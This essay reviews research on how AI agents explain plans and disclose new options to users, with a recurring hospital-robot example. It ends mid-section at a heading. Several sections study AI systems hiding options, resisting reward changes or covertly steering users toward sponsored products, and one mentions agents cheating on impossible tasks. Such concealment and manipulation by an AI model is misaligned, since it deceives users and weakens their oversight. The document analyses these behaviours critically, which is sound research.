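Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, treat an explanation as a list of corrections to the user's model. The robot keeps its best plan, π*, and looks for corrections that would make π* the best plan in the user's model too. They call this task *model reconciliation*. Let E be the set of corrections and M̂ the user's model after the robot has made them. The explanation is complete if

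C(π*, M̂) = C*(M̂)

A *minimally complete explanation* is the smallest set of corrections after which no plan looks better to the user than the robot's. In the hospital, the only correction needed is that the tunnel is open. With that correction, the tunnel takes 4 minutes in the user's model and corridor A takes 10.

Showing that a plan works isn't always enough. Suppose the user also wrongly believes there is a three-minute route through the kitchens. They would hear about the tunnel and ask why the robot didn't go through the kitchens, so the robot has to correct that belief as well. Explaining only the actions in the robot's plan wouldn't correct it. Listing every difference between the robot's model and the user's would, but the list could be very long.

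A minimal explanation can also stop working when the user learns something else. The 2017 paper's example is Fetch, a robot that must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before moving, or it may topple over. Its plan is to pick up a block, tuck in its arm, move and put the block down. The user knows neither requirement, so tucking looks like a wasted step. The robot can explain it with one correction, that moving requires a tucked arm. But if the user later learns that moving also requires a lowered torso, the plan will seem to be missing a step, because they don't know that tucking the arm also lowers the torso.

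A *minimally monotonic explanation* is the shortest explanation that no further correction can undermine. For Fetch, it has two parts: moving requires a lowered torso, and tucking the arm lowers the torso. Similarly, a hospital user who has approved the tunnel might change their mind after hearing about a step at the entrance, unless the robot has already mentioned the ramp.

To find a minimally complete explanation, the algorithm starts from the user's model and changes one fact at a time to match the robot's. It solves a new planning problem after each change, and stops when the robot's plan is the best one in the changed model. Ten differences give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible models. In tests on Blocksworld, the search took 2 to 19 seconds with three differences, and between 48 seconds and nearly two hours with ten. In the Rover problems, the explanation needed only one or two of the ten differences,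 but in problems about transporting packages it needed four or all of the five.

### Choosing a plan that needs less explaining

The robot can also choose a slightly worse plan that is easier to explain. In *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, Chakraborti and colleagues present an algorithm that makes this trade-off, called MEGA (Multi-model Explanation Generation Algorithm). It chooses a plan π and a set of corrections E together, to minimise

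|E| + α · (C(π, Mᴿ) − C*(Mᴿ))

|E| is the number of corrections, and the part in brackets is how much more π costs than the robot's best plan. The plan has to work in the robot's model and be optimal in the user's model after the corrections. The weight α is the number of corrections the robot is willing to make to save one unit of cost.

If α is 0, the robot ignores the extra cost and picks the plan that needs the fewest corrections. This is the most explicable plan, though it may still need explanation if the plan the user expects is impossible. If plan costs are whole numbers and α is larger than the number of differences between the models, the robot always picks its own best plan and gives the shortest explanation for it.

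In the hospital, corridor A needs no corrections but takes six extra minutes, for a total of 6α. The tunnel needs one correction and takes no extra time, for a total of 1. The robot therefore explains and takes the tunnel if α is more than 1/6, meaning that one correction counts for less than six extra minutes.

The main demonstration uses the rescue robot in a collapsed building. The commander expects it to take a path that rubble now blocks, so it has two options:

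- **Clear some rubble from another passage.** This takes a lot of effort, but the robot has to make only one correction, that the expected path is blocked.
- **Go through an opening left by a collapsed wall.** This is the robot's best plan, but it needs three corrections. Two stretches of the new path are clear, and the expected path is blocked.

Let d be the extra cost of clearing the rubble. The first option totals 1 + αd and the second totals 3, so the robot switches to the better path when α is greater than 2/d. If d is 10, for example, it switches when α is above 0.2.

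MEGA needs only one search for all values of α, but the search can be slow. It took 1 to 45 seconds when the models had two differences, and 53 seconds to 93 minutes when they had ten. A 93-minute search wouldn't be worth running to save a hospital robot six minutes on one trip, but the robot could run it overnight for a route it will use every day.

### What people did with the explanations

Chakraborti and colleagues tested these ideas on 27 people, who played the commander in a simulated rescue. Each saw 12 maps, with a warning that the robot's map might be different. For each map, they said whether the robot's plan was the best one. They gained 50 points for a right answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. The researchers also threatened a 400-point penalty for accepting a plan that couldn't work, although there were no such plans.

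The robot's best plans had the longest explanations and the lowest costs. The last two columns of this table apply the MEGA objective to the averages:

| Plan | Average number of corrections | Average cost | MEGA total | Lowest total when α is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's best | 2.5 | 5.5 | 2.5 | above 0.5 |
| Balanced | 1 | 8.5 | 1 + 3α | between 0.13 and 0.5 |
| Explicable | 0 | 16 | 10.5α | below 0.13 |

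On average, avoiding explanation altogether nearly tripled the plan's cost, but a single correction removed most of the increase. The averages come from partly different maps, so the thresholds are rough.

People asked for explanations less often when the plan was explicable, but they still asked about a third of the time. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this partly to the threatened penalty and partly to how hard it is to check a plan, even on one's own map. *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2021) also reports the opposite error. When the robot's plan should have looked poor on the participants' map, they failed to ask for an explanation about 40% of the time.

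The agent therefore has to bring up the new route itself, because many users would remain uninformed if it explained itself only when asked. If the hospital user sees the robot disappear behind a service door and doesn't ask why, they may have approved of the tunnel, or they may not have thought about it.

Most participants who asked for an explanation then judged the plan correctly, and a majority strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown. But every plan they saw would have worked, so the study doesn't show whether the explanations would have led people to trust a bad one. The sample was small and young, and 22 of the 27 were men. Only 25 cases involved a balanced plan, and only 40 involved an explicable one. The published counts also don't seem to match, since 27 people with 12 maps each would have judged 324 plans, but the paper reports 382 cases that needed explanations.

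### Explaining a plan and asking permission

Model reconciliation explains a plan that the robot has already chosen. Chakraborti and colleagues allow for a user who disputes a correction and persuades the robot to change its model. But their definition doesn't cover a user who accepts every correction and still doesn't want the robot to use the route.

In the hospital, "the tunnel is open" is a complete explanation because it makes the tunnel the quickest route in the user's model. Mentioning the sterile store would lengthen the explanation without making the route any quicker, so an algorithm that looks for the shortest explanation will leave out the one fact that might make the user refuse.

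When the robot asks for permission, it also needs to say what the new plan does that the expected plan wouldn't. Mechergui and Sreedharan's list of states that no user-optimal plan visits would be a good starting point because it includes the store. But it also includes every stretch of the tunnel and every other unused room, so the robot would have to work out which of the states on its new route the user might care about.

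The shortest explanation may even be empty. If the new route combines three lifts that the user knows about but has never put together, the two models are identical and there is nothing to correct. The theory assumes that the user can plan as well as the robot, so it implies that they already expect the lift route. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest relaxing this assumption, for example by allowing for users who consider several good plans and not only the best one. A useful message about the lifts would still describe the route and compare its time with corridor A's. Some participants in a related study similarly added cost comparisons to their corrections without being asked.

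Another difficulty is that the user may never have heard of the tunnel. Sreedharan and colleagues represent an action missing from the user's model as one with a precondition that nothing can satisfy. This works well for planning, because the user will never expect the robot to take the action, but it treats a user who is unaware of the action as one who believes it is impossible. The algorithm would count "the tunnel is open" as one correction, although this user would first need to know that the tunnel exists, where it starts and where it goes.

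The user also has to believe the robot. A user who watched builders brick up the tunnel last week may reply that the robot's map is wrong. If the user is right, telling them about the route has saved the robot a wasted trip. The robot's explanation can correct the user's model only where the robot's own information is accurate.

### When the robot is unsure what the user believes

All these methods start from the user's model, which the robot can only estimate. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore give the robot a set of models the user might have. In their rescue example, the robot is unsure about four of the commander's beliefs, which gives 2⁴ = 16 possible models. A *conformant explanation* is a single set of corrections that makes the plan optimal in all of them.

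The robot can check two models instead of all of them. It builds the most permissive model consistent with what it knows about the user, in which every doubtful path is open, and the least permissive, in which every doubtful path is blocked. A plan that works in the least permissive model works in all of them, and if no plan beats it in the most permissive model, no plan beats it in any of them. With 16 possible models, this reduced the average search time from 936 seconds to 292.

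A conformant explanation may tell people things they already know. Sreedharan and colleagues warn that this can be annoying and may reduce trust in the robot. They suggest that the robot instead ask first, for example whether the commander knows that a certain path has collapsed. If the commander does, the robot's plan may already make sense without further explanation.

The hospital robot could ask, "Did you know that the tunnel is open?" The question itself informs a user who didn't know, so the robot doesn't need to make a separate correction. But the robot will ask only when it is unsure what the user believes. If it is wrongly confident that the user knows where the tunnel leads, neither its questions nor its explanation will mention the store.

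### How much to tell

A robot that mentioned every difference between its map and the user's would soon be a nuisance. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation – An Empirical Study*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) warn that too much irrelevant information can overload a commander and make them lose track of the situation.

They also asked people to explain a robot's plan. Participants saw the plan on an accurate map and marked corrections on a teammate's faulty map to show that the plan was correct and the best available. The 12 people with no limit on length mostly corrected every difference. The researchers told another 10 to use as little information as possible, and this group mostly gave minimally complete explanations. The maps had few differences and nobody was short of time, so the first group may have had little reason to be brief. Even so, the result suggests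 that people don't naturally stop at the smallest set of corrections that justifies a plan.

Some participants suggested saving effort, when the plan is already complete, by not explaining what a teammate can work out. For example, a teammate who has seen the robot come out of a corridor they thought was blocked can infer that it was open. This makes sense for an explanation after the event, but by then it is too late for the teammate to object.

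For a new route, a simple calculation can help to decide whether a flag is worth the interruption. Let q be the probability that the user will welcome the route, s the points it saves on each trip, n the number of trips still to come, and k the cost of the user's attention, in points. Compared with deferring, a flag is worth sending if

q · s · n > k

If the user is equally likely to welcome or refuse the tunnel, telling them about it on the first of a thousand trips is worth 0.5 × 6 × 999 = 2,997 points, far more than a minute of anyone's time. A shortcut that saves ten seconds once is worth at most a sixth of a point.

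The calculation assumes that each flag burdens the user equally and that the user answers each one with equal care. But the fortieth flag of a shift may get much less attention than the first. A user who has started approving messages without reading them might approve the tunnel, even if the message mentions the store. The robot therefore has to hold back trivial flags to keep the user's attention for the ones that matter.

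### Explanations that persuade without informing

A complete explanation convinces the user that the robot's plan is the best one, but false statements can do this too. The 2017 paper on model reconciliation requires every correction to the user's beliefs to agree with the robot's own model. Without this rule, according to the paper, a planner could give explanations it knows are untrue.

*Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (2018) describes a situation in which a lie would be convenient. A rescuer is taking a roundabout path through a damaged building. A teammate asks why, because their old map shows a direct path through a door on the left. Rubble now blocks several passages, and the rescuer has to report every blockage to explain the detour. A single false statement, such as "that whole wing has collapsed", could replace the list.

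True statements can mislead as well. In their book on human-aware planning, Sreedharan and colleagues use "lie" only for statements the agent knows are false. But they acknowledge that one could call minimal explanations lies by omission, because these may stay short by relying on the user's other false beliefs. Suppose the hospital user thinks the tunnel runs under the car park. "The tunnel is open" is then true and complete, but the user will agree to a route that doesn't exist. The book raises a similar concern about explanations an agent puts together after choosing a plan, from reasons it didn't use to choose it.

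Honest explanations may also be less persuasive than dishonest ones. *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (2026) cites a 2025 paper, co-written by Epstein, which found that deceptive explanations by language models changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. Training an agent to write flags that users agree with could therefore produce misleading flags. A better test would be to ask users, after they read a flag, where the route goes and what it would change.

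### Routes the user has no terms for

The tunnel is easy to describe to anyone who knows the hospital. Other routes may depend on things the user has no concept of.

In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth explains why this makes it hard to consult people about what they want. People care about latent variables, which are quantities in their model of the world that they can't observe directly, such as the happiness of someone they will never meet. If X is the latent variables and u(X) is how much a person values them, the person can judge an action a only by their own estimate, E[u(X) | a].

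An AI system could show people pictures of possible outcomes and ask them to rank the outcomes. In Wentworth's example, one outcome includes a genocide in a distant country. If the genocide doesn't appear in the pictures, people will rank that outcome as highly as one without it. The system may then learn to keep such things out of the news instead of preventing them.

Asking people to rank actions, which is closer to what a flag does, also has problems. They may be unable to work out all the consequences, and their model may be too inaccurate to predict them. An action may also be missing from their model, as in Wentworth's example of describing genetic engineering to premodern people. The person then can't estimate E[u(X) | a] at all, because their model doesn't contain a.

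Even if the person can't understand the action, an agent may be able to tell them about its effects. The hospital user cares whether the store is sterile, which they can't see. The robot's model might instead contain the number of particles at every point in the room. If "sterile" means that the count near the shelves stays below a certain limit, the robot can tell the user that a route will leave the store sterile, even if they couldn't follow an explanation of the airflow. But some things people care about, such as the happiness of ghosts in Wentworth's example, may not correspond to anything in a better model.

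In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to train an AI system to make such translations honestly. They imagine a vault that protects a diamond. An AI system predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and people choose the sequence whose predicted video looks best. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and in one of them a thief swaps the diamond for a fake. The predicted video looks perfect, although the system's model must in some sense contain the theft to predict the video correctly.

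An obvious solution is to add a *reporter*, a part of the system that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can train it on simple cases where they know the answer. But two very different reporters would do equally well in this training:

- **The direct translator** looks up the answer in the system's model and puts it into human terms.
- **The human simulator** works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions, and gives that as the answer.

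The two reporters give different answers only where a person would be fooled. If people sometimes make mistakes in the training answers, the human simulator will score higher than the other reporter, because it copies the mistakes.

New routes are such cases. Suppose the hospital robot has learned to answer questions by predicting what its user would say. If asked whether any route is faster than corridor A, it would answer "no", because the user thinks the tunnel is sealed. It would answer most questions about the building correctly but never reveal a route that the user believed impossible.

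Christiano and colleagues consider several ways of favouring the direct translator, and find a possible failure in each. People could set up tricky cases and record what really happened, but only cases that people understand. AI assistants could teach people more about the world, but this might take far more computing power than training the original system. People could also try to adopt the system's own model, but that model might not contain anything they recognise as a diamond. The Alignment Research Center's announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI system's model of the world and a human's.

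These arguments are about the worst case. Christiano and colleagues want a method that works however a system represents the world, so they reject a proposal if they find one plausible way it could fail. They accept that existing language models may use mostly human concepts. They also limit the problem to questions with clear answers, such as whether the diamond is in the room. "Does this route pass through the sterile store?" has a clear answer, but "Would this route make the store less safe?" may not.

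### How often language models speak up

To flag a new route, an agent has to notice that the user's understanding of the problem is wrong and then say so. In Ruan and colleagues' study of programming conversations, agents recognised and adapted to fewer than a fifth of the faulty instructions.

An agent can adapt without telling the user. In the case of the package that was already installed, an agent could quietly switch to the right environment and get the program running. The user would still think the package had been missing, and might make the same mistake the next day.

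Sikes and Sreedharan's experiments are more directly about asking the user. None of their language models asked a question unprompted, but this isn't surprising, because the models had no real user to ask.

Agents may also need an accepted way to report a problem. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 cheated much less when it could hand an impossible task to a person. An agent that can pause and ask has more reason to mention a doubtful route than one that can only finish or fail.

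None of these three studies tested a route that works but that the user believes impossible. Researchers could test this by giving an agent a map with an open tunnel and a user who assumes the tunnel is sealed. They would need to record separately whether the agent uses the tunnel, whether it tells the user beforehand, and whether it mentions the sterile store. If they counted only reports of the open tunnel, an agent that always reported it but never mentioned the store would get a perfect score.

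## Whether an agent gains by keeping the user unaware

A hospital robot with the same goals as its user has no reason to hide a good route, but a robot that only maximizes its score may have a reason to. Suppose the tunnel forks into a 7-minute branch through the sterile store's loading bay and a 4-minute branch through the store itself. The user would deduct 1 point for the loading bay and 5 for the store, but the robot's scoring rule includes neither deduction.

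| Route | Robot's score | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor A | 10 | 10 |
| Tunnel and loading bay | 13 | 12 |
| Tunnel and store | 16 | 11 |

A user who knew about all three routes would permit the loading bay and refuse the store. If the robot mentions only the store, the user compares 11 points with 10 and agrees. By hiding the loading bay, the robot scores 16 instead of 13, although everything in its message is true. The user ends up slightly better off than before the message, but worse off than if they had heard about both routes.

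### The model

Auster and Pavoni study this kind of hiding in general. A principal needs someone to choose an action and delegates the choice to an agent, such as a procurement manager who buys equipment for an organisation. Each action is a number y, which could stand for how elaborate the equipment is. The best choice depends on the state θ, a number between 0 and 1 that describes the needs of the job. In the paper's main example, the payoffs are:

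Principal: −(y − (θ − β))²

Agent: −(y − θ)²

The agent's ideal action is θ and the principal's is θ − β, so the agent always wants something more elaborate. The bias β measures the conflict of interest. No money changes hands, and the order of moves is:

1. The agent reveals some actions, and the principal adds them to the ones they already know.
2. The principal writes a list of permitted actions, which can include only actions they know about.
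3. The agent learns θ and chooses an action from the list.
4. Both receive their payoffs.

A principal who knew every action would want to use the agent's information without giving in to its bias. If the states are spread evenly enough, the best list contains everything up to a cap, ŷ. The cap is the principal's average ideal action in the states where the agent would like to go higher:

ŷ = E[θ − β | θ ≥ ŷ]

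If θ is uniform, meaning every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the average state above ŷ is (1 + ŷ)/2. The cap is therefore 1 − 2β, which is 0.8 when the bias β is 0.1.

A principal who has never heard of action 0.8 must use the closest action they know as the cap. The agent can exploit this by hiding all actions between ŷ − Δ and ŷ + Δ. The two ends of the gap are equally far from the ideal cap, so the principal is indifferent between stopping at the lower end and also allowing the upper one. Auster and Pavoni assume that the principal breaks such ties in the agent's favour. Without that assumption, the agent could get the same result by moving the upper end slightly closer to the ideal cap.

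To hide the gap, the agent has to settle for ŷ − Δ in states just below the cap, where it would prefer a slightly higher action. But it loses little from a small departure from its ideal action, and it gains from the higher limit in every state where the old cap was much too low. If the state is uniformly distributed, the agent does best with Δ = 2(√2 − 1)β, or about 0.83β.

Putting a bias of 0.1 into these formulas gives Δ ≈ 0.083, so the agent hides the actions between 0.717 and 0.883. The expected losses in this calculation are:

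| | Principal knows every action | Agent hides the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted actions | 0 to 0.8 | 0 to 0.717, and 0.883 |
| Principal's expected loss | 0.0087 | 0.0095 |
| Agent's expected loss | 0.0027 | 0.0009 |

The principal's loss rises by a tenth and the agent's falls by about two-thirds. Removing 0.883 from the list wouldn't help the principal, whose loss would still be 0.0095 because a limit of 0.717 is too tight when the job is demanding.

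### When the agent reveals everything

The size of the gap depends on the conflict of interest. With a bias of 0.2, the cap falls to 0.6 and the agent hides everything between about 0.434 and 0.766, a range twice as wide as before. With no bias, the principal has no reason to set a cap and the agent gains nothing by hiding actions.

The agent also reveals everything if the principal already knows about the action at the cap. It then can't get a higher action onto the list, so it wants as many lower ones there as possible. A principal who knows about 0.75 but nothing closer to the cap limits the gap to 0.75–0.85. But a principal who knows every action below 0.7 and above 0.9 gets no protection, because the agent didn't want to hide any of those. In the hospital example, hearing about the loading bay from a porter would be enough to protect the user.

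A principal who can describe every action but doesn't know which ones are available is in a stronger position than one who is unaware of some actions. The uncertain principal can permit any action up to 0.8 that turns out to exist, which closes the gap. Auster and Pavoni note that the agent might still try to raise the cap by leaving the principal uncertain about which actions near it are available.

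### Lists of permitted and forbidden actions

A list of permitted actions gives the agent a reason to disclose, because the agent can't use an action until the principal knows about it. Suppose the principal in the numerical example initially knows only the action 0.4, which is the best single action for them. If the agent always had to take that action, the principal's expected loss would be 0.083 and the agent's 0.093. The agent therefore reveals everything outside the gap, and the principal's loss falls by about 0.074, to 0.0095. That is less than 0.001 above what it would be if the agent revealed the gap too.

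A list of forbidden actions gives the agent no reason to disclose actions the principal hasn't thought of. The agent can already take them, and the principal might forbid them after hearing about them. If the principal starts out knowing only a few actions, the agent can take its own ideal action in nearly every state, so its loss is close to zero and the principal's is about β², or 0.01.

In this example, the forbidden list is only slightly worse for the principal than the permitted one. The harm is limited because, in the model, the agent's ideal action is never more than 0.1 away from the principal's. A user who has never heard of the sterile store has no such guarantee about the routes they failed to forbid.

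The hospital robot's original instructions work like an empty list of forbidden routes. The scoring rule penalises no route, so a robot that aims only to maximise its score can use the tunnel without telling anyone. If the instructions instead permitted only corridors A and B, the robot would have to mention the tunnel before it could gain from using it.

The principal could also try to permit actions it doesn't know about by describing them generally, such as "any route that stays out of clinical areas". Auster and Pavoni point out that this may help or hurt, depending on details the principal doesn't know. A cautious principal might therefore prefer to name each permitted action.

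### Renegotiating after the agent learns the state

A permitted list rules out some good actions. The principal can recover some of them by adding a clause that lets the agent propose a new action after learning θ. The principal then either accepts the proposal or keeps the original list.

Suppose the list contains everything up to 0.717, as well as 0.883. If θ is 0.82, the agent's ideal action is 0.82. It would choose 0.883 if limited to the list, but it proposes 0.82 instead. The principal's ideal is 0.72, so accepting the proposal moves the outcome from 0.163 above that ideal to 0.1 above it, which is better for both sides.

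The principal sometimes does worse by accepting a proposal than by refusing it. If θ is 0.75, the agent proposes 0.75, but the principal's ideal is 0.65. If the principal refused, the agent would take 0.717, which is closer to 0.65. But the principal doesn't see θ and can infer only that the agent prefers 0.75 to everything on the list, which puts θ between about 0.734 and 0.816. Across that range, accepting is better for the principal on average.

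A fully aware principal would learn more from the same proposal. They would realise that the agent could have proposed 0.74 or 0.76 instead, work out that θ is exactly 0.75, and refuse. The unaware principal can't draw this conclusion because they haven't thought of the neighbouring actions. Their limited inference allows so many proposals to succeed. With the list held fixed, the clause reduces the principal's expected loss from 0.0095 to 0.0092 and the agent's from 0.0009 to 0.0005.

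But an agent that expects to renegotiate will reveal less at the start, because it can't make the principal forget an action once it has revealed it. It can fill in the lower actions later, so it only needs to get the highest possible action onto the original list. To do this, it hides the widest gap that the principal's existing knowledge allows.

The next table uses Auster and Pavoni's formulas with the same bias of 0.1. It assumes that the principal accepts every proposal they could reasonably accept, as the paper does when comparing the two arrangements.

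| Known action nearest to the 0.8 cap | Principal's loss without renegotiation | Principal's loss with it | Agent's loss without renegotiation | Agent's loss with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.0090 | 0.0089 | 0.0012 | 0.0011 |
| 0.70 | 0.0095 | 0.0093 | 0.0009 | 0.0003 |
| 0.60 | 0.0095 | 0.0100 | 0.0009 | 0 |

In the last row, the agent hides every action between 0.6 and 1 and gets action 1 onto the list. It can then use renegotiation to reach its own ideal action in every state. With this bias, renegotiation helps the principal only if they already know an action within about 0.121 of the cap.

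A robot that mentions a new route only when asking to use it is renegotiating in this sense. Each request may look reasonable compared with the routes the user knows, but the user can't compare it with the requests the robot chose not to make.

### Evidence from Italian investors

Auster and Pavoni (2022), in *Limited Awareness and Financial Intermediation*, looked for this kind of hiding in the advice banks and brokers give to small investors. In Italian household surveys from the 1990s, only about 65% of potential investors had heard of stocks and about half had heard of mutual funds. Their model predicts that advisers who earn more from products that are risky or hard to sell will show inexperienced clients a few extreme products and leave out the moderate ones.

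The researchers surveyed 1,362 people online about a financial product each had acquired between 2007 and 2017, and measured their knowledge of finance with an index of 17 yes-or-no items. More knowledgeable people reported that advisers had offered them more products and less extreme choices. An increase of one standard deviation in knowledge was associated with a decrease of about a quarter of a standard deviation in how extreme the offer seemed. Less knowledgeable people also bought products that were riskier, more exotic and harder to turn into cash. The results for the number of products and how extreme they seemed held when the researchers controlled for wealth, education, risk tolerance and product type.

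The survey fits the model, but it doesn't show that advisers hid anything on purpose. An adviser might give a beginner a short list to avoid confusing them. People who saw more products may have learned more as a result. Some respondents were remembering a conversation from ten years earlier. The measure of how many products advisers offered was crude, since 92% of people chose the lowest category, one to five. When the researchers used only the more objective items in the index, the link with the number of products was no longer statistically significant in one of their analyses, although the link with extreme offers remained.

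The same paper extends the model to advisers who compete. A client who consults two advisers learns about the products that both reveal and hires the one who reveals more. Advisers therefore hide less when clients are more likely to consult someone else. If they can profit even from fully informed clients, strong enough competition leads them to reveal everything. But if they lose money on informed clients and can't turn them away, more of these clients in the market makes advisers hide more from everyone else. The paper also suggests that a regulator could teach investors about a single moderate product, since advisers would then have less reason to hide others.

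### Hiding ability as well as options

An agent can also gain by appearing less capable than it is. In *Strategic Disclosure of Action Space in Principal-Agent Contracts*, Deng and Li (2026) consider a principal who learns what an agent can do by watching it work and doesn't suspect that it is holding anything back. For example, a software developer might hide a quick way of doing a job while the client decides how much to pay.

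Suppose a job is worth 20 to the principal and costs the agent 4. The agent behaves for a long time as though the job cost it 20. The principal concludes that nobody will do the job for less and pays 20. The agent then keeps the whole surplus of 16 and the principal gets nothing. (The principal is indifferent between paying 20 and dropping the job, and Deng and Li also settle ties in the agent's favour.)

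If the principal can check costs, the agent must actually bear any cost it claims. Deng and Li prove that the agent can still secure at least 1/e (about 37%) of the largest possible surplus, or at least 5.9 in this example. The principal never does better than if they had known the agent's true abilities.

Sometimes, however, an agent gains by making the user aware. In an example in *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025), a principal designs contracts without having thought of one type of agent. An agent of that type would lose money under every contract offered, so it does better by making the principal aware that its type exists. Similarly, a robot that can't climb stairs gains nothing if its user has never considered this and gives it only routes with stairs.

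### Incomplete contracts

Economists had studied gaps in agreements long before they modelled unawareness. A complete contract would specify what the agent receives for every action in every state of the world. Real contracts are incomplete for many reasons. The parties may fail to think of something, or decide that working out another clause isn't worth the effort. They may leave out a condition that no court could check, or plan to renegotiate when they know more. One party may keep quiet about a gap because mentioning it would reveal valuable private information.

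Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, apply this theory to reward functions. They argue that misspecified rewards are usually unavoidable, for many of the same reasons that contracts are incomplete, and that designers should plan for gaps instead of treating them as accidents. The hospital user who didn't mention the tunnel would be an ordinary case of someone not thinking of every circumstance.

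Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also explain how a conflict of interest can arise even when an agent only has the desires its designer gave it. An AI system pursues the reward as stated, and if this differs from what people want, either the system or its user may gain at the other's expense. They call such a system weakly strategic. A strongly strategic system could also manipulate people or resist changes to its reward. For example, if it predicts that its designer will rewrite the reward, it may withhold information to keep the old one. They describe their ideas about strongly strategic systems as speculative, and *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) calls their paper mostly a conceptual framework.

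One way to reduce the conflict, from economic theory, is to "sell the firm to the agent", so that the agent receives all the profit and bears all the cost of its decisions. For an AI system, the equivalent would be a reward that includes everything the user cares about. This would remove the hospital robot's reason to hide the loading bay, but the user couldn't write a reward that complete.

People could also treat an agent's willingness to ask for help as evidence of its alignment. A misaligned system has more to lose from human intervention, because the intervention is more likely to change what it does. But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield warn against relying only on the number of requests. A system could ask often about choices where it already agrees with people and stay silent about the others. For example, a hospital robot could report every blocked corridor but never mention the store.

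People also rely on implied terms to fill gaps in contracts. A worker paid for each box they carry will still walk around a vase in their path, because they know others would blame them for breaking it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that AI systems will need a similar ability to predict what a community would consider wrong. This ability could keep the hospital robot out of the sterile store even if the user had never thought about it. It would stop the robot from hiding the loading bay only if the robot predicted that people would object to the omission and gave weight to their objection.

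### What carries over to an AI agent

A hospital user who would deduct 7 points for entering the store will refuse the tunnel if told about it. A robot that maximises the score as written therefore gains 6 points a trip by not telling the user, while a robot that counts the deduction gains nothing.

The first robot will hide the tunnel deliberately only if it can predict how the user would respond. A robot that plans only its route might also fail to mention the tunnel, but only because its instructions don't ask for a report, so silence alone isn't evidence that a robot is hiding the tunnel deliberately.

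Auster and Pavoni's principal knows the size of the agent's bias and chooses the best list in response, but a user usually doesn't know how an AI system's aims differ from their own. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, write that even if AI agents are optimisers, we can't be sure what they are optimising. Designers can in principle choose an AI agent's preferences, though, while an employer has to accept that workers have interests of their own. Deng and Li's wage results also don't apply directly to an unpaid robot.

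The company that runs an AI system can be another source of conflict. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sponsored product that costs more than an otherwise equal one. The user would want the cheaper product, but the company may earn more from the sponsored one.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured how well such steering works. The researchers asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book using either a search engine or an AI agent, and secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. When an AI agent tried to persuade people, 61.2% chose a sponsored book, compared with 22.4% when the sponsored books were placed in search results. Most people didn't notice the steering, and fewer than 10% detected it when the researchers told the agent to conceal its intent. The agents were following instructions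 to promote certain books, so the experiment shows that hidden steering can succeed but doesn't show that AI agents choose to do it on their own.

An agent can also steer people through its questions. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes a shopping assistant that asks mainly about features on which the sponsored product does well. The user answers truthfully but never gets to mention a feature they care about more. The shoppers in the tests were simulated, so the results don't measure harm to real ones.

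In *Loyalty Capture* (2026), language models advised company executives whose interests might conflict with the company's. In one trial, a model noted in its reasoning that the chief executive's bonus depended on a profit target of $9.8 million, and that ending a research programme would raise profit from $9.77 million to $9.845 million. Its recommendation instead cited money already spent and better short-term returns elsewhere. In other cases, models openly gave the bonus as a business reason, so the paper doesn't conclude that the models recognised a conflict and concealed it.

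A user may be able to counter some of this by asking for a comparison. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated four earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations with twelve language models. Adding a short prompt removed the preference for sponsored products in every model, although the prompt didn't cover recommendations of harmful products. A comparison helps only if it includes the option that matters. A table of hospital routes that left out the loading bay would still lead the user to approve the route through the store.

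## When the agent may act without asking

Asking takes time, so even a robot that gains nothing by hiding the tunnel may have a reason not to ask about it. Whether it should ask depends on how likely the user is to object and how bad an unwanted trip would be.

### A rule for one delivery

The following rule is an illustration, not an established standard. Let G be what the user gains from the new route if they would approve of it, and L what they lose if they would object. Let p be the probability that they would object, and c the cost of asking, including any delay. If deferring counts as 0, the other two choices yield on average:

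Acting: (1 − p)G − pL

Asking: (1 − p)G − c

Asking avoids the loss because a user who objects will say no, and the robot will take corridor A. The expected gain is the same either way, so acting without asking is better only when pL is less than c.

Suppose the tunnel is 6 points better than corridor A, and the minute spent waiting for an answer loses 1 point. A user who objects to the sterile store would deduct 66 points for it, making the tunnel 60 points worse for them than corridor A.

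| Chance of objection | Acting | Asking | Deferring | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.34 | 4.94 | 0 | Act |
| 5% | 2.70 | 4.70 | 0 | Ask |
| 90% | −53.40 | −0.40 | 0 | Defer |

With these numbers, the robot should act if the chance of objection is below 1/60 (about 1.7%), defer if it is above 5/6 (about 83%), and ask if it is in between.

A large gain doesn't by itself justify acting without asking, because a user who would approve gets the gain either way. The size of the gain matters when the gain would be lost by waiting for an answer. If nobody can answer for six minutes, asking saves no time even if the answer is yes. The robot then has to choose between acting and deferring. Acting is better if p, the probability that the user would object, is below G/(G + L), or about 9%, where G is the gain if the user would approve and L is the loss if the user would object.

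The rule covers a single trip. Suppose the robot will make a thousand trips and the user would never find out about the tunnel unless the robot asked. If there is a 1% chance that the user objects, acting without asking loses 600 points on average, while asking once loses 1 point.

An agent can't ask about everything. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, imagine a household robot that checks with its owner before picking up a mug, rinsing a plate or touching a cushion. The robot would be safe but practically useless. They conclude that when asking has a downside, the best agent will sometimes take an action of uncertain value without asking.

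### Searching for routes that seem safe

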